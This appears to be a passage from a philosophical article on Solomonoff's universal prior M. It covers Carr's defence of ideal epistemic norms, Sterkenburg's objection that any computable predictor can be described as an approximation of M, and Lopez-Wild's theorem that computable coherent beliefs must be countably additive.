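Others accept that the ideal is unattainable but deny that this counts against it. In 1997 Solomonoff proposed that algorithmic probability, his name for the theory behind M, could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. According to a 2009 abstract reprinted in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, the theory's uncomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". The usual approach is to limit whatever M leaves unlimited, above all the number of computing steps, and to raise those limits as resources grow.

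Carr defends unattainable ideals more generally in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), which is about rational belief, not Solomonoff's prior. Ideal norms may require infinitely precise probabilities and certainty about every logical truth. Carr holds that these norms apply to real people, who fail to meet them.

Carr compares ideal and non-ideal norms to the rules of a library. Members must return books on time, pay a fine if they don't, and answer the collection agency if they don't pay the fine. Someone with an overdue book has broken the first rule, but the later rules still apply. Similarly, someone who has forgotten part of their evidence should condition on the part they remember. For Carr, people ought always to adopt the best beliefs still open to them. Ideal and non-ideal norms differ in which human limitations they take as given.

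An agent with a noisy thermometer can follow the ideal rule, because the noisy reading is all the evidence it has. It therefore does not need a fallback rule of this kind.

Carr's main reason for studying the ideal is that lower standards are partly arbitrary. We excuse people for limited memory but not for overrating their driving. Both failings are common, and people can reduce both with effort, so it is hard to find a principle that justifies excusing only the first. We don't need such a principle if the ideal makes no allowance for human limitations.

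This defence suits Bayesian conditioning better than it suits M. Each universal machine gives a different version of M, so someone has to choose one. Carr notes that if convention determines the one correct set of standards, theories such as objective Bayesianism, which aims to narrow down the rational priors, may belong partly to non-ideal epistemology. A version of M that depends on a conventional choice of machine would then not be a pure ideal either.

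Carr also denies that moving closer to the ideal is always an improvement. In one of Carr's examples, a person jumps straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, and an ideal reasoner could make it, but most people would call it a lucky guess.

For a simpler example, suppose the ideal probabilities are 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain, and a betting agent starts with 0.5 for each. If it corrects only the first number, it gets closer to the ideal. But it will now pay 0.9 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't, so it spends 1.4 to get back exactly 1. Even if an agent could measure its distance from M, reducing that distance would not always improve its decisions.

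### Sterkenburg's objection

Sterkenburg argues that any computable method counts as an approximation of M. If so, the advice to approximate M rules out no computable method. For any computable predictor, even one that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability, we can design a universal machine whose programs begin with a label that selects a hypothesis. The label 1 selects this predictor, and every other valid label starts with a hundred 0s. An approximation that considers only labels of up to 100 bits then makes the same forecasts as the predictor.

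A higher limit brings in the other hypotheses, but their total weight is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. They hardly affect the forecasts until one of them has predicted about 100 bits better than the favoured predictor. So someone can describe any method machine-learning researchers adopt as an approximation of M, and we learn nothing about the method from that description.

Sterkenburg argues that a defender who counts only natural universal machines needs a separate argument for the machine, which would look suspiciously like an argument for a particular inductive bias. An inductive bias is the set of assumptions that makes a learner good at some problems and bad at others. M also owed its status to succeeding on every computable source, and no computable approximation has that property. The remaining advice, to consider as many hypotheses as possible, hardly requires Solomonoff's theory.

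The objection rules out using M as a guide to choosing methods, but M can still serve as a bound. On any sequence, a predictor whose program is 1,000 bits long can beat M by at most about 1,000 bits in total. So a source that is hard for M is also hard for every predictor with a short program, even if nobody can compute or approximate M.

### Computability as a norm

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild builds computability into the norms from the start by requiring an agent's beliefs to form a probability function that a program can compute. He sets aside noise and limits on time and memory, so the same standard applies to people, computers and dogs.

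Lopez-Wild places this approach between Carr's ideal and theories of bounded rationality, whose standards vary with each agent's abilities. The approach keeps a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can". If no program can satisfy a norm, no real agent is obliged to satisfy it, though agents may still try.

His main theorem concerns how probabilities add up. Bayesians generally accept finite additivity, which means that the probability that one of two incompatible events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this to infinite lists of events. De Finetti rejected the extension because it rules out a fair lottery over the whole numbers. The tickets' probabilities would have to sum to one, but they sum to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is the same positive number. A merely finitely additive probability avoids the problem by giving zero to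 every finite set of tickets and one to the set of all tickets.

According to Lopez-Wild's theorem, no program can compute a merely finitely additive probability. In the lottery, suppose a program has to compute the probability of a set of tickets, which it receives as a stream of facts such as "ticket 3 is in the set". If the set contains every ticket, the program must output a number close to 1 after reading only finitely many facts, perhaps about the first million tickets. It would output the same number for the set that contains only those million tickets, because the same facts fit that set, but that set has probability 0. The program fails for the same reason that no program can compute the step function at zero.

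Lopez-Wild concludes that an agent whose beliefs are coherent and computable must have countably additive ones. But the theorem is less general than he states, because it depends on which events the agent considers and how it learns about them. Suppose the agent considers only finite sets of tickets and sets that leave out finitely many. Each set has a finite description, such as "only 3 and 7" or "all except 3 and 7". A program can then compute the fair lottery's probabilities by returning 0 for every description of the first kind and 1 for every one of the second.

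The approach excludes M as a prior, and every prior it allows rules out some computable sequence in advance. Because conditioning is not always computable, Lopez-Wild also asks which rule should replace it, but leaves the question open. For noisy measurements with a computable error density, the agent can keep Bayes' rule.

### What this implies about powerful reasoners

A noisy, finite reasoner cannot track another of equal capacity in full detail and do anything else at the same time. A reasoner with a billion bits of reliable memory may need all of them to store the state of another such reasoner. It might still forecast the other's average behaviour, which can take far less memory.

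Ideal reasoners do no better without a reflective oracle, because AIXI has no hypothesis about a world that contains AIXI. Among computable reasoners, two deterministic programs that each simulate the other before answering will never finish. A computable reasoner may still predict many equally powerful reasoners well, but for every computable predictor there is some computable sequence it fails to predict.

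The positions on universality are closer than they seem, because none of them includes a universal predictor that a program can run. Defenders of noisy models can promise success on average in bounded, noisy worlds, while those who prefer the ideal can point to M, which is universal but impossible to build. If Sterkenburg is right that every usable learner has a bias, the useful question about a powerful system is which kinds of problem it handles badly.

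The positions differ most on whether more computation always helps. On the gold-standard view, machine learning gets closer to M as researchers scale up their resources. More computation lets a predictor consider more programs, but it can make a particular forecast worse, and there is no general method for telling when the forecast has settled. Lopez-Wild's approach does not address the question because it leaves out running time.

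In a noisy world, extra computation can stop being useful. With σ = 0.01, running each program for about seven steps is enough to extract nearly everything a thermometer reading reveals about which program ran. A million times more computing power would add almost nothing, whereas a thermometer ten times as accurate would make about three more steps worthwhile. Computation remains valuable when the evidence is clear but hard to interpret. For example, an eavesdropper can receive an encrypted message without error and still need an enormous amount of computation to read it.
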